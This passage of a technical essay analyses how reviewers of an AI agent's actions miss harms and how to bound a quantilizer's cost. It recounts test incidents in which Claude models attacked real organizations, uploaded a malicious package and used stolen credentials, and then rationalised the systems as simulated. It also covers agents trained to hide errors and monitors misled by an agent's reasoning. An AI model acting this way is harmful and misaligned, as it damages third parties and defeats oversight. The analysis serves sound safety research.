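Participants were rarely aware of these failures. In 79% of the cases where a silent defect remained, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checking the recorded steps of an agent that operates a computer also missed small errors with large effects. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. Designers therefore shouldn't use reviewers' confidence to estimate how much reviewers miss. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn more generally that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control.

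In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents did not help. The overall fix rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions turned out. They did not check more often in the last three tasks, but more of their checks addressed the actual requirements. Asking reviewers to name the most likely way an action could do harm, and then test for it, might have a similar effect.

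The time participants spent is harder to interpret. They averaged 10.8 minutes when they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they did not, but some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. A minimum reading time might therefore achieve little by itself. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone can't reliably catch agents' errors and that people should supervise while the agent is working. People who review samples from γ could do something similar by following each run step by step, but they would have to review a smaller sample.

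Letting an AI grader do some of the checking would save effort, but human judgment may then add little. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), combining human and AI judgments raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. The AI was wrong and people were right on 8.9% of items, which left little room for improvement.

These experiments still differ from reviewing a sample for a designer. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants were trying to finish a task, and some said afterwards that they had checked less because little was at stake. A professional whose only job was to review might do better. The defects also varied greatly in difficulty, with participants fixing one 8% of the time and another 75% of the time.

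But a professional reviewer would see far fewer failures. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task in which the automatic check had failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive. If vigilance does fade that quickly, the lower rate is more relevant to a sample from γ, where a harmful action will almost always follow a long series of harmless ones.

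## Harms that reviewers cannot recognize from what they are shown

Some harms stay hidden however carefully reviewers read, because the facts that make the action harmful are missing from the material or from the reviewers' knowledge. A second reading may catch a faulty line of code that a reviewer overlooked, but it doesn't supply those facts. A class of harms that reviewers almost never flag is a blind spot, and reviewing a larger sample doesn't reveal it. In the earlier example of 1,000 actions, reviewers who recognized only one of the two harmful ones estimated the average cost at half its true value, even though they looked at every action.

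### What reviewers may lack

Reviewers often can't recognize a harm because they lack a fact about the agent's environment. A log of an agent deleting a folder looks the same whether or not a backup exists. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that ChatGPT users rate its answers without seeing the web pages it read. The researchers expect such gaps to become normal as AI systems do more work in the background.

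A reviewer can also have every relevant fact and still miss a harm because they lack the expertise to recognize it. Most people would see nothing wrong with a prescription that alarms a pharmacist because of another medicine on the patient's list. Lack of expertise is often the easiest problem to fix, since a designer can hire a pharmacist, but there may be no expert to hire for work at the limit of human ability.

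Some harms are delayed. Asbestos insulation seemed to harm nobody on the day builders installed it, and the cancers it causes usually take decades to appear. A reviewer who knows about the link can judge the installation at once, but before anyone knew about it, a reviewer would have had to wait for the cancers to appear.

Waiting is not enough if nobody has thought of the harm. In the 1950s, technicians let chlorofluorocarbons escape from refrigerators. A reviewer could have watched them for 20 years without recording any damage to the ozone layer, because chemists did not propose the connection until 1974. The ordering agent's judge, described earlier, often detected a defect but had no category for it, whereas this reviewer would not have detected a defect.

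### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of its Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. In each test, the model was asked to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and told that it had no internet access, but the machines were online. Neither Anthropic nor the outside firm that built the tests knew about the misconfiguration, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

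In one run, Claude Mythos 5 found a document with instructions for the fictional company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to PyPI, the public registry that programmers use to install Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package in about an hour, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages to check them, which limited the damage.

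In a sealed copy of the registry, the same commands would have harmed nobody. Reviewers who trusted the instructions would have given the run a cost of zero, and adding more such reviewers would not have helped. In another test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web address, and four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company. The model recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. To recognize the harm, a reviewer would have needed to know whether the company had agreed to take part.

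Anthropic discovered the incidents because OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its own models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its test runs, and by the next day it had found six in which models attacked three organizations, the earliest in April. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed, which included a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as serious.

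Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If a reference policy attacked real systems at that rate, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could attack them as often as once in 235 runs. We can infer little about ordinary use from this rate, because these tests ordered the model to break into something and ran without the usual safeguards. But the records of harmful runs had existed for up to six months before anyone asked whether the machines were really offline.

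The transcripts did contain clues that the systems were real. Anthropic showed each tool output from Mythos 5's run, on its own, to fresh copies of the same model, which labeled 79% of the outputs as likely to come from real systems. In its written reasoning during the run, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. When security scanners installed the package, for example, it described them as scripted actors in the exercise.

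A skeptical reader might therefore have found this harm, so the blind spot came partly from the false statement at the start of the transcript. The 79% figure would be weaker evidence if the copies also labeled many outputs from sealed tests as real, and Anthropic notes that such tests commonly include realistic details.

Anthropic read the transcripts carefully but later changed its mind about what they showed. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure, in which models with a false belief about their surroundings did what the test asked. In September, after experiments on edited copies of the transcripts, it concluded that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning had favored whatever let them continue. It also said it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

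### Judging a run from part of the evidence

Lang and colleagues give this problem a mathematical form. A run has a true return G, the total reward for everything that happened in it. A person sees only some of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and judges the run by the average return under that belief, which they write G_obs. The overestimation error is

max{0, G_obs − G}.

If the return counts only harm, so that c = −G and ĉ = −G_obs, this is the missed cost m.

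In one example, an AI agent installs graphics software on someone's computer. The agent can redirect error messages so that they never appear in the log. A person who sees no error can't tell whether the agent left the computer untouched or hid a failed installation. If people assume that nothing failed when they see such a log, training on their ratings teaches the agent to hide errors.

A small version of this example shows what happens to a cost bound. Suppose γ gives equal chances to 1,000 runs, and none of their logs shows an error. In ten runs, the agent hid the error from a failed installation that damaged the computer, at a cost of 50. The expected cost of γ is 10 × 50/1,000 = 0.5. If U happens to favor those ten runs, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will choose only among them, and its expected cost will be 50. The bound that reviewers arrive at depends on what they assume about logs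 with no error:

| Share of clean logs that reviewers think hide a failure | Cost they assign to each log | Bound at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One in 1,000 | 0.05 | 5 |
| One in 100 (correct) | 0.5 | 50 |

Reviewers who know the true rate of hidden harm get the right bound without identifying any harmful run, because they spread the damage evenly over runs that look alike and k depends only on the average damage. Lang and colleagues point out more generally that someone who knew exactly which policy produced the runs, and reasoned perfectly about the environment, could give correct feedback on the policy without observing anything, though they call this case unrealistic. For a cost bound, however, reviewers need to know only the rates of hidden harm, as long as they don't offset those harms with hidden benefits.

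The same method fails badly on the quantilizer's own proposals. Reviewers who look at the ten selected runs see ten clean logs and assign 0.5 to each, when the true average is 50. The figure of 0.5 is correct for γ, but selection has raised the average by a factor of 100. Reviewing proposals measures visible harms efficiently, but a sample from γ gives a safer bound on harms that reviewers can only estimate from a known rate.

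Training the reference policy on human ratings can also increase the missed cost. Lang and colleagues compare the policy that looks best to the human rater with the policy that is best. They prove that, when each situation always produces the same observation, if the policy that looks best is actually worse, it has at least one of two faults. It may increase the overestimation error, which they call deceptive inflation and which adds directly to the missed cost. Or it may give up some real value to make a better impression, which they call overjustification, as when the installing agent fills its log with needless detail.

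Lang and colleagues model one rater with fixed values, who prefers the better-looking run more reliably when the difference looks larger. They consider this optimistic, because real people make other mistakes too. If designers knew exactly how the rater forms beliefs, the ratings would in some cases determine the true return up to a constant. In other cases, so much ambiguity would remain that a policy consistent with all the ratings could still be arbitrarily bad.

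### Asking the model what it knows

When reviewers can't see a fact, the model that acted may have information about it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examine how people might extract that information in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. For each possible plan, the system predicts what a camera will show, and people rate the predicted video. A plan that lets a thief swap the diamond for a fake can earn the same rating as one that keeps the diamond safe. But to predict the video accurately, the system must have somehow represented the swap.

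An obvious remedy is to train part of the model, called the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" in situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answers. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in this training. The direct translator converts the model's own representation of events into human terms, so it answers no when the diamond is gone. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would conclude, so it answers yes if the fake looks convincing.

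Whenever people judge the training cases correctly, both reporters give the same answers, so the training data cannot favor the honest one, the direct translator. If a person mislabels a case, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and the direct translator doesn't, so training rewards the human simulator.

The same thing could happen to an AI assistant trained on reviewers' past judgments. Suppose it learns to predict ĉ(a) from thousands of reviewed actions, and reviewers then ask it about an action whose harm they can't see. If it has become a human simulator, it will give the same estimate the reviewers would have given. They may take the agreement as independent confirmation, even though both estimates leave out the same cost.

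Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work even in the worst case, so they reject a method if they can describe one plausible way it would fail. They thought the simple approach might well produce an honest reporter, and their argument does not show that training usually produces a human simulator. They hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022. Early that year the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas, and its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards. Most proposals explored approaches the center had already considered.

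They also considered adding cameras and sensors that watch one another. They thought this sensible but did not want to depend on it, since a capable enough system might find a plan that fools them all. That concern is much weaker for γ, because people doing ordinary work seldom tamper with cameras, while the vault system searches many plans for one whose video looks good. A quantilizer can make a tampering plan at most 1/q times as likely as it is under γ, so extra sensors could be adequate for a mild quantilizer even if a maximizer could defeat them.

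Sensors help only with facts that somebody thought to record. Anthropic acknowledges that validating the tests' internet access in advance, or reading the network logs more thoroughly, could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. If each transcript had recorded whether the machine had contacted an outside address, reviewers would have had the fact they needed. This check takes little work, but the people who designed the tests saw no need for it because they thought they knew the answer.

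### Critics, debates and automated monitors

A second AI system can help a reviewer who lacks expertise by acting as a critic and listing possible faults in an action. Alternatively, two systems can debate whether the action is harmful while the reviewer judges. Either way, the reviewer can check specific claims instead of having to find the harm unaided. If a critic points out that two medicines interact dangerously, someone with no medical training can look up the interaction.

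Critics and debaters are less useful when none of them has the missing fact. In the hacking tests, a critic could have asked whether the machine was really offline, and an opponent could have replied by quoting the instructions, which were wrong. A reviewer could have settled the matter only by testing the connection. In such cases, a critic helps most by raising a question for someone to investigate.

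In Anthropic's follow-up tests, one group of monitors read an agent's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. They caught every incident except the one involving Mythos 5, where the agent's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and no real harm was occurring. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behavior reliably, but Anthropic ran them on incidents it already understood, which is easier than detecting new ones.

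Fresh copies labeled 79% of the outputs as real, which suggests that critics should see the evidence without the agent's explanation, so that they are less likely to accept a bad one. But a critic that reads isolated pieces can't see harms that depend on a sequence, and would pass every trade in Taylor's share-trading example. A designer could use some critics that read whole runs and others that read only the outputs, and investigate any run on which they disagree.

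Questioning the agent itself is less promising. Anthropic stopped the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when assured that its answer was private. Researchers also asked why it was continuing if there was some chance of harm. It withdrew the admission and asserted that everything was simulated in 56% of these cases, and it stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it lowered its estimate from 5% to 1–2% or less after a single follow-up question that gave it no new evidence.

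Automated review may still be the only practical way to search hundreds of millions of transcripts for a harm people have just learned about. Once Anthropic knew what to look for, its broad scan found all four incidents again. Designers could likewise search old samples from γ each time someone discovers a new kind of harm, and revise k. They would need to keep the full records, because the reviewers' scores alone would not show the harm.

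### Reading a model's internal activity

If γ is an AI model, researchers can look for information in its activations, the numbers its network computes as it works. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). The training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the descriptions have to carry information about the activation.

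Unlike the reporter that Christiano and colleagues feared, this system is not trained to give the answers that a human observer would give, so it is less likely to become a human simulator. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output. Detecting such cases could help show whether a sample from γ reflects how γ behaves in real use.

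However, the descriptions are not always true. Training doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations, and Anthropic warns that the method can confabulate. Anthropic applied this tool and a second one to the Mythos 5 incident, and the results only weakly suggested that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or more confident than that state.

A detector that works on one kind of deception can also fail on another. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, which classifies a model's outputs from its activations. It had scored 99.3%, where guessing scores 50%, on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs after a trigger. It did no better than chance on the team's own models, which had learned to mislead human evaluators without anyone intending it. Those models may have had no internal sign of the errors for the probe to find.

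If so, better tools would not help, because reading activations can reveal only what the model represents. Researchers cannot extract the knowledge that a chemical damages the ozone layer from a model that doesn't have it. If they understand only part of the network, they also cannot conclude from a search that finds nothing that the model lacks the knowledge. And if γ consists of people, there are no activations to read.

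Developers nevertheless need these tools more as models improve. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand networks completely to safety work expected to produce results within about 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reviewers who read what a model writes may see less of how it reached its decision. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade. Anthropic's monitoring already uses tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

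### Records of what happened afterwards

Outcome records can reveal harm that nobody foresaw. If a hospital counts how many patients return within a month, a dangerous combination of medicines may raise that count even if no doctor suspects the combination is harmful.

Someone has to notice the damage and connect it to the action. Anthropic could reach two of the three organizations that its models had attacked, and neither had detected the intrusion. A designer who relied on complaints would have recorded no harm from those runs. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package within about an hour, but Anthropic learned of the upload from its own search of the transcripts.

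Records are also of limited use for judging a new reference policy. A model released last week has almost no history, and a record of people's work doesn't cover what a model of those people might do differently. If designers change γ to remove a fault, they can keep using the old record only for behavior they are confident has stayed the same.

### Can ordinary conduct vouch for itself?

When γ consists of people doing a familiar job, a designer could argue that it needs hardly any review, because people have done the job for decades and the world has already absorbed whatever harm it does. This argument is much stronger when it is based on total losses, because then nobody has to determine which actions caused them.

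Suppose people do a certain job 100 million times a year, and all losses of the kind it could cause, whatever their source, come to $200 million a year. The job can't cause more than the total, so its average cost is at most $2 each time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 then has an expected cost of at most $200. Unlike any sample a team could review by hand, this bound covers harms that depended on facts nobody checked, harms that only an expert would have recognized, and even harms that nobody has a name for, if they appear in the total.

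The limit needs adjusting because several people can contribute to the same loss. If a loss happened only because two people were both careless, either could have prevented it, so the cost of each person's action is the whole loss, and adding up the costs counts it twice. A designer who thinks that up to five people's actions typically contribute in this way could multiply the limit by five, and it may still be low enough to be useful.

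This is probably better evidence than any review for quick, visible harms in an old, common job, but it is much weaker for slow harms. Suppose a harm takes 20 years to appear, and people did the job about 10 million times a year 20 years ago and do it about 100 million times a year now. This year's losses come from the 10 million earlier jobs, but the calculation divides them by 100 million, so it understates the average tenfold. A designer who knows about the delay can divide by the earlier number. But if the harmful practice began only ten years ago, its losses have not appeared yet, and no correction to the record can account for them.

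Survivorship bias can make conduct look safer than it is. If 1,000 traders each have a 1% chance every year of ruining themselves and their clients, about 904 will still be trading after ten years. A designer who builds γ from the records of those 904 will find no disasters. Including all 1,000 traders fixes this, but that does not work for a disaster that would have left nobody to keep records, because anyone who looks back will find that it has not happened, whatever its probability was.

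A record, like a sample, can also be too short to contain the rare harms that account for most of the average. If one job in a billion causes $10 billion in harm, these disasters add $10 to the average harm per job, five times the $2 limit the designer calculated. Yet a year's record has about a 90% chance of containing none. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could make them as common as one job in 10 million, or about ten a year if it did all the work.

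Selection can cause harm even through acts that the record covers well, because some acts are harmless only while they are rare. Perhaps one bank customer in 10,000 withdraws all their money on an ordinary day, and decades of records show that this does no damage. If AI agents managed everyone's accounts and quantilized with q = 0.01, as many as one customer in 100 might do so on the same day, and the bank might run out of cash. The theorem accounts for the increase in frequency but assumes that the cost of each withdrawal stays the same. A designer would need records of days with 100 times the usual rate of withdrawals to check that assumption, and ordinary conduct provides very few.

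## Measuring how much reviewers miss

A designer who knew the detection rate s, the share of harmful actions that reviewers flag, could allow for missed harms when setting k. Designers can't get s from the reviewers' own records, but they can measure it by planting harmful actions in the sample, or estimate it from the overlap between what independent reviewers find. Neither method accounts for harms that nobody has imagined and no reviewer can see.

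### Planting known harms

Airports already use threat image projection software, which adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and displays a message when the screener catches it. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

A designer could do the same by mixing 100 planted harmful actions into 10,000 draws from γ. If reviewers flag 60 of the 100, the estimated detection rate s is 60%. The designer can make a plant by changing a step in a real run, for example by removing the agent's check that a backup exists before it deletes a folder. The designer knows that the edited run is harmful, and it otherwise looks like the rest of the sample. Plants that are too easy to catch make the estimate of s too high.

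Reviewers should see the planted harmful actions during the real review, not in a separate test. People tend to miss fewer targets when targets are common, so a test full of harmful actions would probably overstate s, the share of harmful actions that reviewers catch.

Planting also changes how people search. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Mark Becker and colleagues asked students to search 250 displays for a letter T among similar shapes, and 10% of the displays contained one. Adding 50 displays that always contained a T, with feedback after each, helped students find more of the Ts in the other displays, and false alarms stayed below about 2%.

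The benefit depended on which targets the researchers planted. In a second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was the same letter, students became better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. In a later experiment with 81 students, one letter made up 80% of the planted targets and the other 20%. The students' hit rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the common letter. For the rare letter it rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, an increase that could easily be chance.

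Eye tracking suggested why. Students first looked at shapes resembling the letter the researchers planted most often, and did not inspect more shapes overall. Becker and colleagues think that planting one letter often makes people expect more targets of that kind. Planting harms to measure how often reviewers detect them therefore tends to raise detection of those harms most. A designer who applied the common letter's 79% detection rate to both letters would overstate detection of the rare one by nine percentage points.

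The plants may not have to match real harms exactly. Becker and colleagues describe an earlier baggage-screening experiment in which planted guns and knives helped people find other guns and knives. They suggest that a varied set of weapons might help with weapons in general, but nobody has shown this. The plants can also be too different from the real harms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes another experiment, in which a water bottle that appeared in 44% of images did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%.

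Chen and Howe's own results were less encouraging. They compared two systems. In one, two people checked each image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person checked each image, and planted targets raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the experiment with more realistic images, planting increased both hits and false alarms, and people were about equally good at telling targets from distractors under the two systems. Only seven pairs of observers took part in each experiment, so the comparison is imprecise. A designer who uses plants should measure false alarms as well as hits.

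Planting works well for a blind spot that someone already suspects. If designers doubt that reviewers can tell whether a deleted folder had a backup, they can plant 20 deletions of folders that had none. If reviewers flag none of these, the designers know that the log needs to show backups. But a high detection rate for planted cases is evidence only about the kinds of harm that somebody thought to plant. In Anthropic's hacking tests, nobody planted a run with a live internet connection, because the people who built the tests believed the machines were offline.

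### Comparing reviewers with each other

Two reviewers who work separately can provide evidence about harms that nobody planted. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one reviewer finds 20 harms, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's 20, so that reviewer seems to catch about half of all harms. If 15 is half, there are 30 in total. In general,

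N ≈ (harms found by A) × (harms found by B) / (harms found by both) = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

The two reviewers found 25 different harms between them, which leaves five that neither saw.

If there were 30 more harms that neither reviewer could see, both lists would stay the same and the estimate would still be 30, although the total would be 60. The method therefore estimates only how many harms the reviewers missed by chance, and omits any they could not have found.

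Harms that are merely hard to spot also cause this error. Suppose there are 40 easy harms, which each reviewer catches 90% of the time, and 40 hard ones, which each catches 10% of the time. Even if the reviewers catch each harm independently, each finds about 40 harms, and about 33 of these are found by both. The estimate is 40 × 40 / 32.8, or about 49 harms in total. The reviewers have found about 47 between them, so they would conclude that they had missed about two, when they had actually missed about 33.

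The estimate is too low when harms that are easy for one reviewer to spot also tend to be easy for the other. It can be too high if the reviewers specialize, for example if one mostly catches security problems and the other medical ones. Two people checked 80 of the ordering agent's conversations for Zhang and colleagues. They flagged 15 and 9, with 8 in common, which gives an estimate of about 17 defective conversations, one more than the 16 they flagged between them. But both read the same transcripts, so the overlap is no evidence about defects that a transcript doesn't show.

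Designers can use similar reasoning to estimate how many kinds of harm a sample has not revealed. Suppose that in 3,000 actions, 12 kinds of harm appear exactly once and six appear exactly twice. A formula that the statistician Anne Chao published in 1984 gives an estimate of at least 12²/(2 × 6) = 12 unseen kinds. A result due to I. J. Good and Alan Turing gives a chance of about 12/3,000, or 0.4%, that the next action shows a new kind. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise that chance to as much as 40%.

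*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper bound on the chance of encountering a kind of failure not yet seen. The bound remains valid however long testing continues, so testers can stop whenever it is low enough. It held at least 95% of the time in the paper's experiments, as intended. In one experiment, a language model sorted the failures into 451 categories by how someone would fix them.

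These methods count a new kind of failure only if someone or something recognizes it as a failure. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which uses Chao's approach for a different purpose, notes that the estimate errs low. The estimate covers what a particular sampling process has not yet drawn, and leaves out anything the process could never find. A designer's reviewers are part of that process, so the estimate omits failures they could never recognize.

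### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

Language models would be convenient second reviewers, but different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. On a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

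Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this overlap with a score that is zero when two models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The more accurate models overlapped more. The researchers warn that people may rely more on AI reviewers as mistakes become harder to find, just as those reviewers come to miss the same mistakes.

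Shared mistakes also affect a single AI reviewer if γ is a language model. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of those from a more accurate Llama model. This can happen because, as Kim, Garg and colleagues explain, a judge marks a wrong answer correct if it would have given the same one. A reviewer built from a model like γ could therefore have a low detection rate for the mistakes that γ tends to make.

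Both papers mostly study multiple-choice questions and models from 2025 or earlier, and neither establishes what causes the overlap. A newer paper, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), found similar overlap among 15 models tested on legal questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. Designers looking for missed harms might therefore do better to investigate every harm that any model flags than to rely on a majority vote, if they can handle the false alarms.

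People share mistakes too, though the available figures come from other tasks. Chen and Howe cite research on visual search in which a second person often missed the same targets as the first. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three language models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters. Those people answered different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests two people's errors may be more independent than two models' errors.

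To see how much correlation matters, suppose γ's sample contains 100 harms and each of two reviewers misses 30 of them. Nobody has measured these correlations for reviewers of AI actions, so the table uses correlations from the forecasting research for illustration.

| Correlation between the reviewers' misses | Harms found by at least one | Estimated total | Harms neither found |
|---|---|---|---|
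| 0 | 91 | 100 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 87 | 92 | 13 |
| 0.77 | 75 | 75 | 25 |

With a correlation of 0.77, the reviewers appear to have found everything, although they have missed a quarter of the harms.

Giving reviewers different evidence should help more than adding reviewers who see the same evidence. In the earlier example of 60 harms, two reviewers found 25 and could never have seen 30. If an engineer who checks network logs finds 12 of the 60, and is equally likely to find harms the reviewers found and harms they missed, about five of the 12 will be on the reviewers' lists. The reviewers' combined detection rate is then about 5/12, and the estimated total is 25 × 12/5 = 60. This estimate includes the harms the reviewers could not see, because the network logs contain facts that the transcripts lack. It still omits any harm that appears in neither source.

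### Correcting the flag rate

Once a designer has a detection rate, there is a standard way to correct for it. Let f be the share of reviewed actions that reviewers flag, p the prevalence of harm, s the detection rate and a the false alarm rate. Reviewers flag a share s of the harmful actions and a share a of the harmless ones, so

f = ps + (1 − p)a.

Solving for p gives

p = (f − a)/(s − a).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Suppose reviewers flag 218 of 10,000 actions, catch 60% of harmful actions and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones. Then p = (0.0218 − 0.01)/(0.6 − 0.01) = 2%. The raw flag rate of 2.18% is close to the true rate here only because the missed harms and the false alarms nearly cancel out.

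When harm is rare, most flagged actions are false alarms, so a small error in the assumed false alarm rate can badly distort the estimated prevalence. If prevalence were 0.01%, these reviewers would flag about 101 actions in 10,000, and only 0.6 of them would be harmful on average. A designer who put the false alarm rate at 0.9% instead of 1% would estimate a prevalence of about 0.18%, roughly 18 times too high. It usually makes more sense to have a careful colleague recheck every flagged action. Because the colleague may wrongly dismiss some real harms, the designer should send the planted actions through both stages and count only those that the reviewers flag and the colleague confirms.

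*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2026) applies the correction to language models used as judges. It estimates the judge's error rates from examples that people have also labeled, then calculates an interval that reflects the limited number of both labels and judgments. In tests on human preferences between chatbot answers, the 95% intervals contained the true figure 95–99% of the time. They were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average, which may be acceptable for comparing chatbots but is too wide to show that harm is rarer than one in 1,000.

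Lee and colleagues prove that the correction still works if harm is more common among the labeled examples than in the main sample, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. This helps with planting, since a designer will usually plant far more harms than γ produces. The condition is plausible for a language model that reads each action separately, because it has no way to learn how common harm is. It is less plausible for people, whose expectations change with what they have just seen.

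A judge's error rates can also depend on which model it is reviewing. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, calculated s − a for a judge grading two models' answers to biology questions and got 0.18 for one model and 0.53 for the other. The correction divides by s − a, so a one-point error in the flag rate becomes an error of more than five points at 0.18 and about two at 0.53. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models led to the confident conclusion that the better model was worse. A designer who changes γ should therefore measure s again.

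### When reviewers flag nothing

The correction is uninformative when reviewers flag nothing, which is the result a designer most hopes for. If there are also no false alarms, f and a are both zero, so p = 0/s = 0 whether reviewers catch 99% of harms or 1%. Zhang and colleagues make this point about the ordering agent, whose automated gate flagged none of 100 conversations, although people confirmed 23 defects in them.

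A measured detection rate still allows an upper bound. Each draw from γ leads to a correct flag with probability ps. The chance of no flags in n independent draws is therefore at most (1 − ps)ⁿ, and by the rule of three one can say with 95% confidence that ps is below about 3/n. Dividing by s gives

p ≤ 3/(ns).

False alarms would only make a sample with no flags less likely, so ignoring them is safe.

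Suppose reviewers flag none of 10,000 draws from γ but catch 60 of 100 planted harms. With 95% confidence, their true detection rate is at least about 51%, so harmful draws make up at most 3/(10,000 × 0.51), or about 0.06%, of γ. Each of these two limits has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would then do harm at most 6% of the time. If reviewers had caught every harm, the limit would have been 3%.

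The limits depend on the number of plants as well as the share that reviewers catch. If reviewers had caught six of ten plants, the lower limit on s would be about 0.30 and the upper limit on prevalence about 0.1%.

This calculation assumes that γ's real harms are as easy to catch as the plants. If they fall into several classes with different detection rates, a sample with no flags limits only the sum of each class's prevalence multiplied by its detection rate:

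p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … ≤ 3/n.

The total prevalence could be highest if all the harm belonged to the class that reviewers catch least often. The guaranteed limit is therefore 3/n divided by the lowest detection rate. With 10,000 draws and no flags:

| Lowest detection rate of any class | Limit on prevalence under γ | Limit for a quantilizer with q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.033% | 3.3% |
| 60% | 0.05% | 5% |
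| 30% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 2% | 1.5% | no limit |
| 0% | no limit | no limit |

The average detection rate across all plants can't replace the lowest rate for any one kind, because the average depends on how many of each kind the designer chose to plant. Suppose 95 of 100 plants are obvious harms that reviewers always catch, and the other five are in a blind spot, where reviewers always miss them. The average is 95%, but it would be 50% if the designer had planted 50 of each. Neither figure gives an upper limit on how much of γ's harm is in the blind spot.

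Measuring every class separately takes many plants. Suppose there are ten classes, the designer plants ten harms from each, and reviewers catch all 100. For all ten lower limits to hold together with 95% confidence, each must hold with 99.5% confidence, so the designer can conclude only that every detection rate is above about 59%. If the ten classes cover every harm γ can do, which no number of plants can establish, prevalence is then at most about 0.05%.

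Knowledge from outside the review can bound the harm that reviewers miss. For example, an agent with no access to patients' records can't do harm by altering them, whether or not reviewers would notice. A designer can also use other evidence, such as accident reports, to bound one class of harm, and apply the formula to the rest.

### Certifying γ with an imperfect judge

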